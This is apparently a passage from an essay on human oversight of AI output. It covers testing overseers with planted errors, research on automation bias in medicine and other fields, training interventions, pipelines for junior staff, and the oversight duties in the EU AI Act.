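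The same calculation gives the other results:

| | Alone | With an AI that is right 60% of the time | With an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 85% | 70% | 92% |
| Candidate B | 75% | 80% | 94% |

An employer who tested both candidates without AI would hire A, but A makes about 50 percent more mistakes than B with the weaker AI and over a third more with the stronger one. A would do better working alone than with the weaker AI. Unaided skill still matters, because an overseer who rejects an answer has to find the right one. If A learned to catch a little over 60 percent of the AI's errors, A would be the better choice with either AI.

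B's advantage also depends on how often B accepts the AI's right answers. If B caught the same errors but accepted only 70 percent of the right answers, B's accuracy with the stronger AI would fall to about 89 percent, below A's. With the weaker AI, B would still be ahead of A, at about 77 percent. A fair test therefore mixes planted errors with correct outputs in roughly the proportion the overseer will see at work.

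The test also needs enough errors. A short test can screen out very poor checkers but cannot rank good ones. With ten planted errors, A would match or beat B about 5 times in 100 by luck. An employer would need nearly 200 errors per person to distinguish reliably between people who catch 50 percent of errors and people who catch 60 percent.

People don't always act on what they notice, though the formula assumes they do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They revised only 21 percent of their own ratings after seeing an error, hardly more than the 17 percent they revised after seeing a correct rating. Employers should score a candidate's final decision as well as whether the candidate noticed a problem.

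Overseers' habits also change on the job. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI tool to find blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or become less careful. Some still rejected half of its reports, while others accepted nearly all. A hospital can't tell which of these radiologists is the better overseer without knowing how many rejections were right, so it would need to repeat the test with planted errors from time to time.

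### When overseers share an assistant

A company might try to make up for weak overseers by having three people check each output. Suppose each independently catches 30 percent of errors. A majority will object to a wrong output only 22 percent of the time, so a majority vote catches fewer errors than one person would. If one objection is enough to trigger a closer look, the three catch 66 percent. But if each also rejects 5 percent of correct outputs, about 14 percent of correct outputs will get an unnecessary closer look.

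These figures hold only if the overseers make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same assistant and it misses an error, they will probably all miss it. In the extreme case, three overseers catch no more errors than one would, but their agreement makes the company more confident. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, similarly notes that a final arbiter can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them.

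People sometimes follow a machine's wrong opinion less readily than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions on mammograms when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8 percent compared with 85.0, because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers only partly made up for them.

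Overseers can stay more independent by recording a judgment before they see the AI's answer or each other's. The company then keeps whatever they know that the model doesn't, which would be lost once they adopted its view. It also learns which cases people disagree about and can track their unaided skill over time. This doesn't help with errors that people and the AI would have made anyway, for example because both learned from the same mistaken textbook.

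### Training that has been tried

General training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

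Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped. Doctors without it might have done even worse. But the trial does show that people can still be swayed by wrong advice after a fairly long course. Prompt training at BCG likewise did not protect the consultants from GPT-4's mistake. Warnings may also do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an intervention that made people trust AI less as a source but did not reduce how much its false statements influenced their reasoning.

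Longer training may make people less likely to over-rely on AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify military targets, then reconsider after seeing advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less than 702 civilians of similar age and education did. All cadets learn about military technology and working with AI, which could explain the difference. But the academy also selects its students, the cadets expect to use such systems in combat, and the civilians came from nine countries. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

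Researchers have more directly tested making people answer before they see the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which this and similar interruptions, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more reliably than the AI's explanations did. Across five other experiments with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who do not enjoy thinking hard.

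*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) adds that people liked AI less when it came with these interruptions. Overseers who work out a first answer to every problem before checking the AI's also save the company almost no time, and people tend to work this way even without being told to. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI that graded tests were inclined to grade the tests themselves. After reflection, they thought it more realistic to check only some, such as tests with unusual answers and those that students had narrowly failed. A company could likewise ask for a first answer only on a random sample of cases and on the most consequential ones.

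Another method is to plant errors in an overseer's ordinary work and reveal them afterward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Some evidence suggests this could work. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied more often on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied, so regular errors might keep people alert. Bowman and colleagues' participants, who saw the correct answer after every question, learned not to trust their model's arithmetic.

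However, the trials with doctors and teaching experts used planted errors to measure performance but did not test whether feedback on those errors improves it. People might learn to recognize only the kinds of errors that were planted. Trainers would therefore have to use real mistakes and collect new ones whenever the model changes. They also need a safe way to remove each planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

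Giving people help as they make a decision can improve their oversight of AI without much training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

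The traffic light was based on the average rating of three AI models from different developers. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the three models had a fair chance of spotting them. If ChatGPT made a real mistake, the other models might make it too, and the light could be green. The trial shows that good warnings help doctors, but warnings in a hospital would probably be less reliable than those in the trial.

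Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both possible answers before they questioned GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of the questions. This improved people's accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after searching the web, even when the answers were wrong. Giving people time and a search engine does not guarantee that they will look for evidence against the answer they have been given.

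Overseers can also examine the AI's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who saw the assumptions behind an AI's writing plan were the best at spotting errors, but not significantly better than people who saw nothing extra.

Structure may help learners more than experienced staff. Anand and Idan gave some novices a map showing which topics to study and in what order. These novices earned 45 percent of the exam points, compared with 38 percent for novices who had only ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out. Students with less skill at using AI seemed to benefit most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The map made learning easier, but its effect could still be due to chance, and the study did not test whether anyone became better at finding errors.

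A badly chosen structure for working with AI can produce worse results than no structure. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap wrote plans in pairs. One group had to discuss the plan in an online meeting and then have Microsoft's AI assistant draft it from the transcript. The other group could work however they liked. The structured pairs scored 10.7 out of 22 and the others 15.6, and 27 percent of the structured pairs produced no document, compared with 4 percent of the others.

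Many structured pairs never met, so part of the failure was organizational. The structured group also worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, though tiredness is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Employees in the structured group later received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", and were asked to write a document alone. They were more likely to get a perfect score, but their average score was not significantly higher, and more than half of them handed in nothing.

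The case for regular work without AI is mostly an inference from studies of lost skill, such as the drop in detection among Polish doctors who had started using AI in colonoscopies. Such practice could plausibly keep people able to solve a problem themselves when they reject the AI's answer, and it would reveal a decline in skill early. However, some patients or clients would get worse or slower service on the days without AI. Hospitals could reduce this problem by having a second doctor review the unaided cases with AI before anyone acts on them. Trials should compare such a schedule with ordinary AI use, and should include beginners, because only the senior lawyers in the patent-lawyer trial seemed to become better reviewers.

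### Where the next overseers come from

Experienced radiologists and lawyers learned to catch errors through years of junior work. If AI does that work and firms stop hiring juniors, firms will eventually run out of people who can check its work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't. In a study released in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

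Data from other countries are less alarming. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

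The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI made firms cautious about hiring beginners, which could also explain part of the American gap. The Danish result is weaker evidence about beginners, because the earnings and hours of employed people do not show whom firms decided not to hire. These findings are compatible with AI having a real but limited effect on young people in a few occupations. Even a limited effect would matter for oversight if those occupations include programming, law or finance, where companies will need many people to check AI's work.

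Firms that train juniors may lose them to competitors, so a general solution probably requires sharing the cost of training. Governments already do this in some professions. In the United States, Medicare helps pay hospitals to train new doctors. A profession could also require a period of supervised practice before anyone may approve AI-written work on their own, although this would restrict entry and might mainly protect the pay of existing members.

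Hiring juniors is not enough if they just accept the AI's drafts. A law firm could have them write the difficult clauses of a contract before they see the AI's version, then explain each difference to a senior. This would be slower than using the AI's draft, and the senior's time is expensive, but juniors would get practice at both drafting and finding faults in drafts. Exams without AI, such as those German IT apprentices take, can show whether juniors are learning. The exams should also include flawed AI work to correct, since candidate A would easily pass the unaided part.

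### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or grade students. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, overseers must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically.

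Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Even an overseer with formal authority will hesitate to stop the system if their manager counts completed cases per hour, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI should not harm the overseer's career.

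When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This comes close to requiring independent judgments, but two people who look at the same AI-selected photograph may still make the same mistake.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the Act names only over-reliance on AI, not the opposite problem of trusting it too little. It adds that training overseers against over-reliance could lead them to reject good output, which would harm the people the decision affects. It suggests that lawmakers may have accepted more human error to keep humans in charge of decisions.

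The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's duty on AI literacy, Article 4, is broader and has applied since February 2025. Its original wording required developers and users of AI systems to do what they could to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI. A course like the one the Pakistani doctors took might well have satisfied that wording. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many of an AI's mistakes its overseers catch.
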